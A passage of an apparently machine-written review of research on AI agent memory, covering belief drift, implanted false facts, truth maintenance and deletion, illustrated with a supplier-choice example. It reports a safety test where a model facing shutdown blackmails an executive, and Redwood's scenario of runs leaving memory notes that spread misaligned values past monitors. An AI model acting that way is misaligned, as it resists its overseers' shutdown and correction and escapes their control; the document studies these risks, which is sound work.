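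One measure compares the model's error with the size of the user's real change of mind. If new evidence moves a user from 0.8 to 0.2 on some question and the model estimates 0.35, its error is 0.15 on a change of 0.6, so it scores 1 − 0.15/0.6 = 0.75. Retrieval improved this score for every model, by 0.09 on average. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.71 to 0.83.

A second measure is meant to show whether models resist drift when there is no new evidence. Retrieval changed it by no more than 0.03 for any model. Myakala and colleagues conclude that models retrieve a user's earlier view but still nudge the user away from it. Their experiment can't show this, because the conversations already existed and the models only estimated what the user believed. The formula is also flawed because it multiplies the change in the model's estimate by the user's real change. If the user's view stays the same, the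 model gets a perfect score however much its estimate moves.

BeliefShift supports the narrower claim that stored conversations help a model recognise when a person's attitude has changed. It doesn't measure the model's own opinions or actions.

### Agents that repeat stored cases

A record can also favour one option without expressing any opinion. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied records that pair a past task with what the agent did. They found that the more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output, a pattern they call experience-following.

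Similar tasks often call for similar answers, so the correlation alone proves little. In a more direct test, the researchers replaced a driving agent's stored outputs with correct ones and left the choice of records unchanged. A gap in performance between the original and corrected versions appeared at once. It widened over time when the agent saved every case, because bad outputs entered the store as examples and led to more bad outputs.

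The rule for saving cases made a large difference for two agents. An agent that answered questions about hospital records was right 16.9% of the time with a fixed set of 100 examples. Its accuracy fell to 13.0% when it saved every case, including its failures, and rose to 38.9% when it saved only cases where its answer matched the known correct one. The driving agent's success rates under these rules, in the same order, were 40.5%, 32.5% and 50.9%. A third agent, which identified attacks on computer networks, stayed between 60% and 64% under all three rules.

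Deleting records that had repeatedly led to poor results raised the hospital agent's accuracy further, to 42.7%. This worked because the researchers judged the results against correct answers. When a language model judged the network agent's results instead, the same kind of deletion lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

Experience-following is more like a habit than an opinion, but it could have the same effect on Supplier B. If the store contains twenty past orders, all to Supplier A, an agent that copies similar cases will keep choosing A. The buyer could supersede the verdict "Supplier B is unreliable" and see no change, because the order history implies the same preference.

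### Edits that nobody intended

Many agents rewrite their own records to save space, and each rewrite is an edit that nobody has reviewed. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a user says, "I like mild spicy food." The first summary shortens this to "likes spicy food", so the record no longer shows how spicy the user likes it. A later summary turns it into "loves very spicy food", and the agent eventually recommends ghost pepper wings.

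They propose measuring this drift as

$$\delta = 1 - \mathrm{sim}\big(E(M_T), E(K_{\text{true}})\big)$$

where $M_T$ is the memory after $T$ rewrites, $K_{\text{true}}$ is what it ought to say, $E$ turns each into an embedding, and sim is their similarity. If every rewrite adds at most 0.005, a hundred rewrites could add 0.5. Checking the summary against an unchangeable log of the original statements every ten rewrites would limit the drift to about 0.05, plus any error the check leaves behind.

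Lam and colleagues ran no experiment, and their limit depends on the assumption that the check repairs the record. The measure may also miss the change in their own example, since "likes spicy food" and "loves very spicy food" probably have similar embeddings.

There is experimental evidence that rewriting distorts records. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) followed records through repeated rounds of extraction and merging. The records developed substantially more errors about when something happened and whether it was planned, uncertain or already real. In one case, a woman's plan for an academy became a statement that she was actively building it. For a purchasing agent, "the buyer may drop Supplier B" could become "the buyer is dropping Supplier B" in the same way.

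The researchers then changed a single record, keeping its position and surroundings the same. On questions that depended on that record, the failure rate was 84 to 93 percentage points higher with a distorted version than with the correct one, depending on the model. The models had almost no other way to find the answer, so they relied on the distorted record.

Part of the problem is that each summary influences the next. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that an agent that rewrote its learned lessons in place scored 43.2, while one that kept raw records of its attempts scored 76.6. The first agent's score rose by 6.8 points when it could not overwrite old lessons, and by 26.8 points when it also could not see them while writing new ones.

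Summaries can also preserve preferences well. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of personal assistants, describes a user whose tastes in food kept changing. An agent with a regularly updated summary crossed out her old preference for spicy food and pork but kept her minimum restaurant rating. It did better over her 20 tasks than an agent that searched separate records, mainly because the search missed stored preferences. This is only one user, but it suggests that keeping the original statements along with a summary may be better than giving up summaries.

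### Can records change what an agent values?

Herd argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) that an agent with lasting memory will acquire new beliefs, and that these can change the values it works by even if its training never changes. For example, a purchasing agent might be trained to treat suppliers fairly. If it then reads a record that Supplier B falsified its dispatch dates, it may treat B harshly and consider that fair, because the record has changed its beliefs about B but not its disposition to be fair.

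Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a more dangerous possibility, in which an AI system occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. The system usually does little about this, but in one run it leaves a note in memory urging later runs to act. Some of those runs adopt the note's aim and add notes of their own, so a rare attitude becomes common. Values that involve long-term influence might spread especially well, because a run that holds them has a reason to pass them on. Tests before release could miss the problem, since it might arise only after a long series of memory changes that testers can't reproduce.

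Herd's argument requires less and has better support. Geng and colleagues found that answers to moral questions, and some actions, changed after debate while the weights stayed fixed. The drift in MEMDRIFT is less reasoned than the process in the fairness example, since nothing in a record about novels could justify a careless data check. But it shows that records can alter an agent's caution without giving it any argument.

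Redwood Research's scenario requires a run to write down an unwanted value, and later runs to adopt it and write it down again at least as strongly. MEMDRIFT offers some evidence that later runs would adopt it, but its records describe the user, whom assistants have reason to accommodate. A note from an earlier run might have less influence. Xiong and colleagues showed that bad outputs can multiply through a store, but their agents were copying mistakes and had no aim to spread. Rewriting a note could weaken it as easily as strengthen it. Redwood Research calls the risk speculative and knew of no clear concrete examples when it wrote.

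None of these experiments let a store develop by itself over a long period and then tested the agent's values, which limits how well they can test either argument. Dabas and colleagues planted their records, and Xiong and colleagues set the rules by which records entered and left the store. Geng and colleagues let text accumulate, but only within a context, and the text often came from a partner instructed to persuade. *Memory Is a Derivation* let records change through ordinary rewriting but measured factual errors. *Layered Mutability* (2026) comes closer, with an experiment that restored an agent's original self-description after records had built up.

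If records change an agent's values, an operator can return it to its starting point by clearing the store. Redwood Research suggests clearing it periodically, keeping several separate stores, and storing memories as readable text. It also suggests having a second copy of the model monitor the agent without access to its records, so that nothing in the store can influence the monitor. However, the monitor may then lack information it needs. It could detect that the purchasing agent keeps rejecting cheaper quotes from Supplier B, but without the delivery records it couldn't determine whether the agent had a good reason.

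## Does a model believe an edited record or only go along with it?

Suppose the buyer supersedes the verdict "Supplier B is unreliable" with a new record, and the purchasing agent gives its next order to B. The agent may be using the new record as it uses facts from its training, or it may only be following the text in its context and would drop the record as soon as someone questioned it. The order looks the same in either case, but the difference would show later, for example when a sales representative from Supplier A emails the agent to dispute the record.

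### Three tests of belief depth

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. One of the paper's implanted facts is the false claim that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Belief depth has three parts: generality, robustness and internal representation. Because the definition relies on behaviour and activations, it can be used without settling whether a model has beliefs in the human sense.

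Generality means the model uses the fact in related reasoning. Without mentioning the baking temperature, the researchers asked the model for smart oven code, advice on safety rules in commercial kitchens, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out.

Robustness means that the model keeps treating the fact as true when challenged. The researchers told the model that recent training had taught it something false and to answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text that took the fact for granted, and had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.

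To test internal representation, the researchers trained linear probes on the model's activations. These simple classifiers use a weighted sum of activations to label a statement true or false. If a probe trained on ordinary knowledge labels the implanted claim true and the real fact false, the model represents the claim much as it represents that knowledge.

Claude Sonnet 4 also judged the answers in the behavioural tests by comparing them with descriptions of the true world and the false world. The researchers discarded ambiguous answers, so the results cover only answers that clearly matched one of the two descriptions.

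### Prompting, AlphaEdit and SDF compared

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the facts by how plausible the model would find them beforehand.

| Class | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air |
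| Before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The US government abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

The researchers compared prompting, AlphaEdit (a recent model-editing method) and SDF. For prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions that a model reads before the conversation), making each as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For SDF, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 generated documents written as if the fact were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

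Prompting and SDF both did well on generality, except with egregious facts in practical tasks. One of the subtle invented facts was that traders unconsciously place orders at price levels related to the Fibonacci sequence. When the researchers asked whether a finance degree should include psychology courses, the prompted model and the SDF model both recommended them and cited the invented research on traders. The model edited with AlphaEdit gave balanced advice that didn't mention the research. Translating questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean made no difference to the prompted or SDF models, although the SDF documents were all in English.

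The prompted models were much worse at maintaining the false facts when challenged. After the warning about false training, the SDF model still answered that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model correctly answered that voters had defeated it. In the debate, the prompted model defended the false result for a few turns and then conceded that its account was "problematic". Across the 24 facts, the warning lowered belief only slightly in SDF models but substantially in prompted ones.

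The researchers also told the original model to pretend that a fact was true. It played along well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its reasoning. In scenarios where a wrong answer would harm someone, it gave up subtle and pre-cutoff facts far more often than the SDF model did. An agent that only goes along with its records could likewise abandon them when the stakes are high.

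SDF had limits too. A model trained to believe in inverse-cube gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer predicted success fairly well, explaining about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. The after-cutoff class is weak evidence for any method, because the original model already accepted many of those claims. The researchers had taken surprising real events and invented versions in which they never happened, and these sounded more likely than the truth.

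Longer reasoning rarely changed SDF beliefs. In a separate test with six facts, Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason at length before answering, switched between the false and true versions in at most 10% of cases. In one transcript, it mentioned that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that developers may not have trained such models to question their firm beliefs.

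AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often implanted one aspect of a fact without the rest, and applying more edits per claim didn't help. But the comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because it changes one short association at a time and each fact came with several paragraphs of background.

### What the probes found

Prompting and SDF differ less clearly in the internal evidence than in behaviour. With both methods, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most implanted facts as true and the real facts as false. Egregious facts were the main exception. On this test alone, a prompted fact looks like a genuine belief. When the researchers added the warning about false training, the probes' readings fell more for prompted facts than for SDF facts, which matches the behavioural results.

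In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. To succeed, a probe had to rely on a signal of falsehood that carried over to a new subject. It couldn't just flag every fact implanted through synthetic documents, because half of those facts were true.

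These probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all the SDF facts dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated just before it. However, a probe can tell two kinds of statement apart even if the model disbelieves neither. For example, the synthetic documents often described their claims as surprising, and the probe seems to have relied partly on activations connected with what is normal or unusual.

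### How far a prompt resembles a record

Prompting is the closest method in this comparison to editing a record, since both change only the text the model reads. In a summary of their work, Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting does not change a model's underlying beliefs. If the same is true of records, an edited record would change the agent's decisions in routine work, but the change might not last if someone argued against what the record says.

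However, the experiment leaves out much of what a memory store does. The prompted fact was always in the context, so retrieval could not fail. It had no date, confidence score or trust level. All the facts were about the world, and the paper acknowledges that it did not study values or other non-factual beliefs. An agent's wariness of Supplier B is closer to these than to a fact about the world.

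The prompt was also more persuasive than a typical record. When the researchers pasted in the plain description of the false world instead, belief was consistently lower. A short line in a memory store, such as "Supplier B has caused one late delivery", contains even less that could persuade a model.

However, the way a model receives a record may make the record more convincing. In another experiment, the researchers presented a detailed account of the true or the false world in several ways. The account had the least effect in a system prompt and the most when a web search tool returned it to a model working as an agent. Agents that read their memory through file tools, as Anthropic's do, also receive records as tool results, so they might give a record more credence than the prompting results suggest. They may not trust a file of their own notes as much as a web page, though.

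In the same experiment, SDF-implanted beliefs that had survived four turns of argument weakened sharply once the search tool returned a detailed account of the truth. The original model was just as easy to move towards claims that contradicted its training. So if the manufacturer fine-tuned the agent to trust Supplier B but left a detailed, damning report about B in the store, the agent might well follow the report.

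Prior knowledge is another difference. When the prompted model abandoned the Kansas claim, it returned to an answer it had learned in training. A model has no such answer about Supplier B, so it may be less likely to abandon a corrected record about B when challenged than it was to abandon the false facts. Neither this study nor its follow-up tested that directly.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

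Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to combine the convenience of a prompt with the depth of SDF. Ordinary SDF needs a new training run for every fact, so they instead trained a single model to believe any statement inside a "facts" tag in its system prompt. The tag is a pair of markers around the statement, not metadata like a record's date or trust level. They intended the method for safety testing, where it can help if a model believes, say, that nobody is testing it.

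Each training example begins with a system prompt that holds one fact in the tag, followed by a document that takes the fact to be true. In one example, the tag holds the claim that Jupiter's Great Red Spot has disappeared, and the document is an essay saying goodbye to the storm. The researchers masked the system prompt, which means that the model read it but training did not score the model on predicting it. The quantity that training reduces is then

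$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid f, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $f$ is the tagged fact, $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the pieces of the document, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The sum has no term for the words of $f$, so training never rewards the model for producing the tag itself. It rewards the model for writing as though the fact in the tag were true. Across many different facts, that habit could carry over to facts outside the training data.

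A model trained only on documents applied the behavior too broadly. With no tag present, it still followed false facts at a rate of 0.56, compared with 0.10 for ordinary SDF. The researchers therefore added documents based on true facts, so that the tag wouldn't signal falsehood. They also added everyday requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact in the tag, each paired with the original model's answer.

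Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 10,000 false facts, using the same four classes as Slocum and colleagues. The main measure is the belief rate, the share of responses in which the model acts on the false fact and never mentions the tag or the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning.

On simple questions about facts outside the training data, Qwen3-8B's belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts, then by about 0.1 with each tenfold increase in the number of facts, reaching 0.86 at 10,000. The rates in an appendix, which are based only on responses that never cite the prompt, are lower, at about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000. The main figures may therefore include some responses that did cite it.

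The test facts also came from the same generator as the training facts. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate without citation was only about 0.16 after training on 100 facts and rose to about 0.6 after 4,000. When the tag held a news article or policy document instead of a single sentence, the rate fell from 0.77 to about 0.4. The rate could vary similarly in a memory store that mixes one-line notes with long reports.

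Training on the tag damaged the model's ability to tell invented things from real ones less than ordinary SDF did. When asked whether invented things such as "the Ondari River" were real or fictional, the original model gave them a 0.8% probability of being real, the tag-trained model 11.6%, and models trained on a single fact with SDF 34.3% on average. Scores on three general tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

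### Where the trained belief gives way

The tag-trained model came close to ordinary SDF on questions about a fact's consequences and on numerical estimates. In practical tasks, such as debugging code, it cited its prompt far more often. It also fell short on every test with facts dated after its knowledge cutoff. Sutradhar and Roger argue that the model has no other information about these events, so it attributes the claim to the text it has just read. Records about a small supplier are similar, because the model has no other source for their contents.

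The belief was also weaker under challenge than with ordinary SDF. In one test, the researchers asked the model whether a tagged fact was accurate, told it that reliable sources disagreed, and then told it that authoritative references stated the opposite. Across 80 facts, the original model with plain prompting still held the false fact at the end of 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the tag-trained model.

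Results were more discouraging for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After training on 1,000 to 4,000 facts, it acted on the tagged fact in about 90% of responses, but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20%. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that most of its apparent belief was the model following the tag. Training on more facts might change this. Larger models may also be better at keeping track of where a claim came from.

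### Looking for signs of doubt inside the model

Because a model could learn to follow the tag without believing it, the researchers also examined its activations with a tool called a Jacobian lens. At a middle layer $l$, the lens takes the activations $h_l$ and estimates which words they are pushing the model towards:

$$\text{word scores} = W\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l)$$

$J_l$ is a fitted matrix that approximates how a change at layer $l$ would affect the final layer. The rest of the formula is how the model normally turns its final activations into words. The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring words expressed falsity, such as "wrong", "mistaken" or their Chinese equivalents. The table shows the average count just after the model processed the tagged statement.

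| Model | Statement in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Ordinary SDF | False, and the one it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | False, but from another model's training | 0.324 |
| Tag-trained | True | 0.010 |
| Tag-trained | False | 0.013 |

The original model showed signs of rejecting false statements, and the tag-trained model showed almost none. Training may have made the model believe statements in the tag, or it may have made the model stop checking whether they are true. Training also reduced the count of these signs for false statements in the system prompt without the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so part of the change was a general loss of scepticism towards the prompt.

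The lens also failed to predict which beliefs would last. For the tag-trained model, a fact's falsity count barely correlated with how often it survived the two rebuttals (0.03, 95% interval −0.20 to 0.26). If the count measured belief depth well, facts with low counts should have survived more often.

### Training a model not to mention its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that earn a reward. An answer earned the reward if it acted on the tagged fact without naming the tag or system prompt as the source. This stage raised the share of false facts that the model maintained after both rebuttals from 47% to 55%. The model also believed claims from the public datasets without citing the tag or prompt much more often.

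But the reward measured almost the same thing as the belief rate, so a higher belief rate after this stage is hard to interpret. The researchers warn that the stage could teach a model to stop mentioning the tag without changing how much it believes the fact. Testing on different kinds of questions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

In one failed attempt, an early version of the reward gave some credit to indirect references to the prompt. The share of answers that followed the fact rose to 95%, but between 78% and 93% of those answers cited the prompt. In another attempt, with a higher learning rate, the model reached a perfect belief rate by writing almost no reasoning, which left it little room to mention the prompt.

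### A trial in a safety test

The researchers then tried the tag in an existing test for blackmail. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company, and learns from its inbox that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. The researchers placed the same kind of text in different parts of the prompt and counted how often Alex used the affair to pressure the executive. In one text, they stated that the scenario was a real deployment. In another, they gave Alex the goal of putting business results before ethical concerns.

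| Place of the text | Blackmail with the "real deployment" text | Blackmail with the "results over ethics" goal |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | 13 of 120 | 11 of 60 |
| Facts tag | 8 of 120 | 14 of 60 |
| System prompt, outside the tag | 13 of 120 | 23 of 60 |
| User's message | 20 of 120 | Not tested |

The tag did not clearly outperform ordinary text in either case. The goal had its largest effect in the system prompt, where it was worded as "Your primary goal is to...", while the tag contained a statement about Alex's goal. The difference could therefore be due to the wording as well as the placement, since a model may follow an instruction more readily than a description of itself.

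This trial is the closest either study comes to changing an attitude, but it is a poor test of whether deeper belief would help. It used a version of the 27B model that had also gone through the reinforcement-learning stage. The researchers measured only whether the model's behaviour changed, so they do not claim that it believed the facts about its own situation. Training alone also changed its behaviour. With no fact in the tag, the untrained version resorted to blackmail in 121 of 240 runs and the trained one in 33 of 240. Training a purchasing agent to trust its records might similarly make it more or less cautious in general.

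### When naming the source is useful

In the tests of related reasoning, the original Qwen3-8B almost always named the prompt as its source when it went along with a tagged fact. Sutradhar and Roger count such answers as failures, which makes sense for their purpose because a model that writes "according to the provided facts" during a safety test may be role-playing. Its behaviour would then be weak evidence of what it would do if the fact were true. They present their method as a research tool and do not recommend it for deployed systems.

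An auditor would usually want the purchasing agent to say when a claim comes from a stored record. If the agent rejects a quote and writes "a stored record describes Supplier B as unreliable", the auditor can find that record and check the deliveries behind it. If the agent writes only that B is known for late deliveries, the auditor has to work out whether the claim came from a record, came from training or has no source.

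A model that deeply believes a claim can also invent details to support it. In one transcript, the tag held a false claim that the actor Tom Hanks had retired to run a pottery business in Maine. The tag-trained model named the business Hanks Pottery and placed it in Waldoboro, though neither detail was in the tag. An agent that saved such an answer to its memory would create a record with no evidence behind it, and correcting the original claim would not necessarily remove the new record.

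A citation is part of what the model writes, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what produced its answer. A log of the records that entered the context would be a useful check on the citation. Even without one, an operator can count separately how often the agent acts on a record and how often it names that record. By those two measures, the 27B model without reinforcement learning looks much better than its belief rate suggests, because it followed the tagged fact about nine times in ten and usually named its source.

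## What happens to conclusions already drawn from an edited record?

Correcting a record doesn't correct the conclusions an agent has already drawn from it. If the buyer deletes the May delivery record, the conclusion "Supplier B is unreliable" and the rule "Use Supplier A for urgent orders" both stay in the memory store. The agent will keep following them unless the software tracks that they were based on the deleted record. AI researchers were working on this problem in the 1970s, and a memory store would still need the solution they proposed.

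### Beliefs that carry their reasons

In *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program that records the reasons for another program's beliefs. Whenever the reasoning program reaches a conclusion, it sends the truth maintenance system a justification, which lists the beliefs that support the conclusion. The truth maintenance system then labels every belief "in" or "out". "Out" means that the program currently has no reason to hold the belief, not that the belief is false.

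A justification has an in-list and an out-list. If $J(b)$ is the set of justifications for a belief $b$, each with an in-list $I$ and an out-list $O$, the rule is

$$b \text{ is in} \iff \text{for some } (I, O) \in J(b),\ \text{all of } I \text{ is in and all of } O \text{ is out}$$

The out-list holds exceptions. For example, the purchasing agent might conclude from two late deliveries that Supplier B is unreliable, unless the company caused one of the delays. The table shows what happens to the labels when the buyer withdraws the May record.

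| Belief | In-list | Out-list | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Order 118 arrived six days late" (March) | Empty, because it is an observation | Empty | In | In |
| "Order 131 arrived four days late" (May) | Empty, because it is an observation | Empty | In | Out (withdrawn) |
| "Supplier B is unreliable" | Both delivery records | "The company caused the May delay" | In | Out |
| "Use Supplier A for urgent orders" | "Supplier B is unreliable" | Empty | In | Out |

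The verdict's only justification needed both deliveries, so the verdict goes out. The rule then loses its only justification and goes out too, even though it doesn't mention Supplier B.

In the buyer's actual case, the May record is true because the goods did arrive late, so the better edit is to add "The company caused the May delay". This new belief is an exception that invalidates the same justification. It has the same effect on the verdict and the rule, but both delivery records stay. If the warehouse log later proves wrong, withdrawing the new belief restores the verdict without new reasoning. If a quality inspector had supplied a separate justification for the verdict, the verdict would have stayed in throughout.

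Doyle's system also prevents beliefs from being supported only by each other. Suppose the agent writes "We avoid Supplier B" because of the verdict, and later treats that sentence as evidence for the verdict. Without a further check, the agent could keep believing both forever. The system requires every chain of support to end in something that needs no support of its own, such as a delivery record. When the deliveries no longer justify the verdict, the system marks both as no longer believed.

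The system doesn't check whether a justification is good, so it would accept a sweeping verdict based on two deliveries as readily as a careful one based on two hundred. It also depends on the reasoning program to state its justifications. A program that applies explicit rules can do this easily, but a language model writes a summary without producing a reliable list of what the summary is based on.

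### Rational change without reasons

AGM, the best-known theory of belief change, instead treats an agent's beliefs as a set of statements that already includes all their logical consequences. It is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) lists its three operations: expansion adds a belief, contraction removes one, and revision adds a belief while removing whatever conflicts with it. These correspond roughly to adding, deleting and superseding records.

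AGM doesn't prescribe a procedure for these operations. It sets conditions that any rational change must satisfy. For example, a revision must include the new belief, and it must leave the set consistent unless the new belief contradicts itself. A further condition protects old beliefs that cause no trouble:

$$\text{if } \neg p \notin K, \text{ then } K * p = K + p$$

Here $K$ is the set of beliefs, $p$ is the new belief, $K * p$ is the revised set and $K + p$ is the expanded set. If $p$ contradicts nothing in $K$, the agent has to keep everything it believed before.

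This gives the wrong result for Supplier B. The news that the warehouse turned the lorry away doesn't contradict "Supplier B is unreliable", since a warehouse can turn away an unreliable supplier's lorry too. So AGM keeps the verdict. The belief set doesn't record why the agent reached that verdict, so it can't show that the reason has gone. MEMOIR's SUPERSEDE step also looks for contradictions, so it misses this case too.

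The buyer could ask for a contraction that removes the verdict, but would first have to know that the verdict needs removing. AGM also needs a ranking of which beliefs to give up first, and Almeida and Casals note that it offers little guidance on where to get one. Exact revision is too slow for large collections in the worst case. AGM is still useful as a standard, since a store that uses an old value instead of an accepted correction violates AGM's most basic condition. But to find the conclusions that a correction affects, a store needs something closer to Doyle's justifications.

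### Logging what the model read

If a model can't reliably name its reasons, software can at least log which records were in its context when it wrote a new one. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, bases a deletion system on such a log. In her system, a message depends on everything in the context from which the model wrote it, and on everything those earlier messages depended on in turn. The full set of messages that depend on a message $m$, including $m$ itself, is

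$$\mathrm{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \cup \bigcup_{m' \in R(m)} \mathrm{Dep}(m')$$

where $R(m)$ is the set of replies that had $m$ in their context.

In her worked example, a user begins an eight-message conversation by saying that they live in Paris. The model had this message in its context when it wrote messages 2, 4 and 8. A search for the statement finds only messages 1 and 2, but messages 4 and 8 also contain enough to work out the city. Following the links from message 1 finds messages 2, 4 and 8. Limiting the model to the last five messages didn't keep the location out of message 8, because message 4 was still in the context.

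Ohrimenko found similar gaps in consumer products. She removed a fact from the saved memories of Microsoft's Copilot and asked it to forget it, but Copilot mentioned the fact again because it was still in the chat history. In Google's Gemini, she deleted the prompts that named a city, but the information remained in the replies.

A context log is much cruder than Doyle's justifications. A record counts as a parent even if the model ignored it, and the log doesn't show whether the remaining records would have led to the same conclusion. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how far such links spread. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, write memories of long conversations between two people. For each session, the model read the new messages and the three most similar older memories, then wrote a summary and up to eight facts. It produced 967 derived records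 from 2,795 messages.

Each derived record had 24.8 direct parents on average. Through the older memories, it depended on about 167 original messages. Under the cautious rule that everything in the context counts as a parent, deleting one message would remove 58 derived records on average.

The spread follows a simple formula. If a record rests on $f$ messages and someone deletes a random share $p$ of all messages, the record survives with a probability of about

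$$(1-p)^f$$

When 1% of messages are deleted, a record based on 4 messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while one based on 180 has a 16% chance. When Ameur and colleagues repeated the test with the larger Qwen2.5-7B, deleting 1% of messages removed 73.0% of the derived records. The loss fell to 3.8% when that model wrote records from four messages at a time and never read its older memories.

They also tried guessing each new record's parents by linking it only to the three context entries most similar to it. Deletion then removed far fewer records but missed some that mattered. With the larger model, a surviving summary or fact still mentioned the topic of 13 of the 71 deleted secrets. For Supplier B, this method might link the verdict to the two late deliveries but not to a manager's complaint that also shaped it.

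### What survives when only the record goes

In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) distinguish deleting a stored item from removing its influence on everything that depends on it. Evidence of deletion, such as a search that no longer finds the record, isn't enough to show that the influence is gone. Their standard requires testing every declared route by which the information could come back, under each chosen form of access, and testing again after later updates.

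In their larger test, Ameur and colleagues planted 71 messages containing secrets such as door codes. The model copied the exact secret into a derived record in 60 cases. Deleting the original messages left those copies readable.

They also tested Mem0, which stores a separate history of its memories. They gave it six messages, two of which contained secrets, then searched for the relevant memories and deleted every match. No active memory mentioned a secret afterwards, but all three secrets were still in the files, because the history table keeps the text of deleted memories by design. This matters a great deal to someone who wants the information erased, but less to the buyer, because an old verdict in a history table can't influence the agent unless the software retrieves it.

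An agent can still use what is left after a record is deleted. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of each test case. In one, an agent's store received a secret, the software wrote a summary, and the researchers deleted the original record. In the other, the secret never entered the store. After the deletion, one direct question recovered the secret from Qwen2.5-7B in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 built from unfamiliar material. Agents that had never had the secret did not produce it in any case.

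The summary in this test was the text of the records joined together, so it still held the secret. In a second experiment, the researchers stored the three parts of a secret code in separate records, along with the rule for combining them, and made sure that the full code appeared nowhere. The agent reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the test set.

The same could happen with an attitude. If the buyer deletes only the verdict, the agent still has the records of two late deliveries and could reach it again. This is the opposite of the problem with deleting evidence, which can leave the conclusion in place. The buyer therefore also needs to add the cause of the May delay.

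Saleh and colleagues also found that an audit can miss what remains. In one test, the official score for the model Mistral was zero, although 77 of its 104 replies contained the secret. The scoring program checked a different field from the one the model had been told to fill in.

### Influence the agent never mentions

The strongest evidence about attitudes comes from *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents mid-session, after the agents had read a record and used it to write summaries and plans. At that point the information is also in the model's cache, which stores intermediate numbers from text the model has processed so that it doesn't have to process the text again.

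After the researchers deleted the stored record, the information still appeared in the agent's later answers or actions in 86%, 100% and 97% of cases across three sets of tests, exactly as often as when they did nothing. Telling the agent to forget appeared to reduce leaks, to zero on one set. But when the researchers asked six different questions, including what the agent had been told to forget, at least one answer revealed the information every time.

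In another test, the agent chose between two nearly identical providers after its user had withdrawn a preference against one of them. The researchers counted how often the agent still picked the other provider across 30 cases, with the options presented in both orders.

| What the researchers did | Agent avoided the provider (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 |
| Deleted the stored record | 100 |
| Told the agent to forget the preference | 100 |
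| Removed the original text but kept summaries and plans | 80 |
| Removed the exact words everywhere and rebuilt the context | 100 |
| Recomputed the session without the preference | 32 |
| Used an agent that never saw the preference | 32 |

The agent never stated the withdrawn reason in any of these conditions, so searching its answers would have found nothing wrong. Removing the exact words failed because the model had paraphrased the preference in its own notes. When the researchers also removed every mention of the excluded brand's name, avoidance fell to 35%, close to the rate for an agent that had never seen the preference.

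The same could happen to supplier B. After the buyer deletes the verdict, the agent might keep choosing A and cite price or convenience, or give no reason. The comparison with an agent that never saw the record matters because that agent might also avoid B in 32% of choices.

These results concern a session that continues after the deletion. A fresh session wouldn't have the old context or cache, though it could still read any summary the agent had saved to its store. The models were also fairly small, with 7 or 8 billion weights.

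### When old conclusions outnumber the correction

An agent that writes down what it has just read can make an old claim harder to correct. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, tested this with 190 questions in four memory systems, including Mem0. They stored an outdated answer to each question and created three histories. In the first, the software did nothing more with the answer; in the second, it retrieved the answer six times; and in the third, it also saved a new version after each retrieval. They then added the same verified correction to every history.

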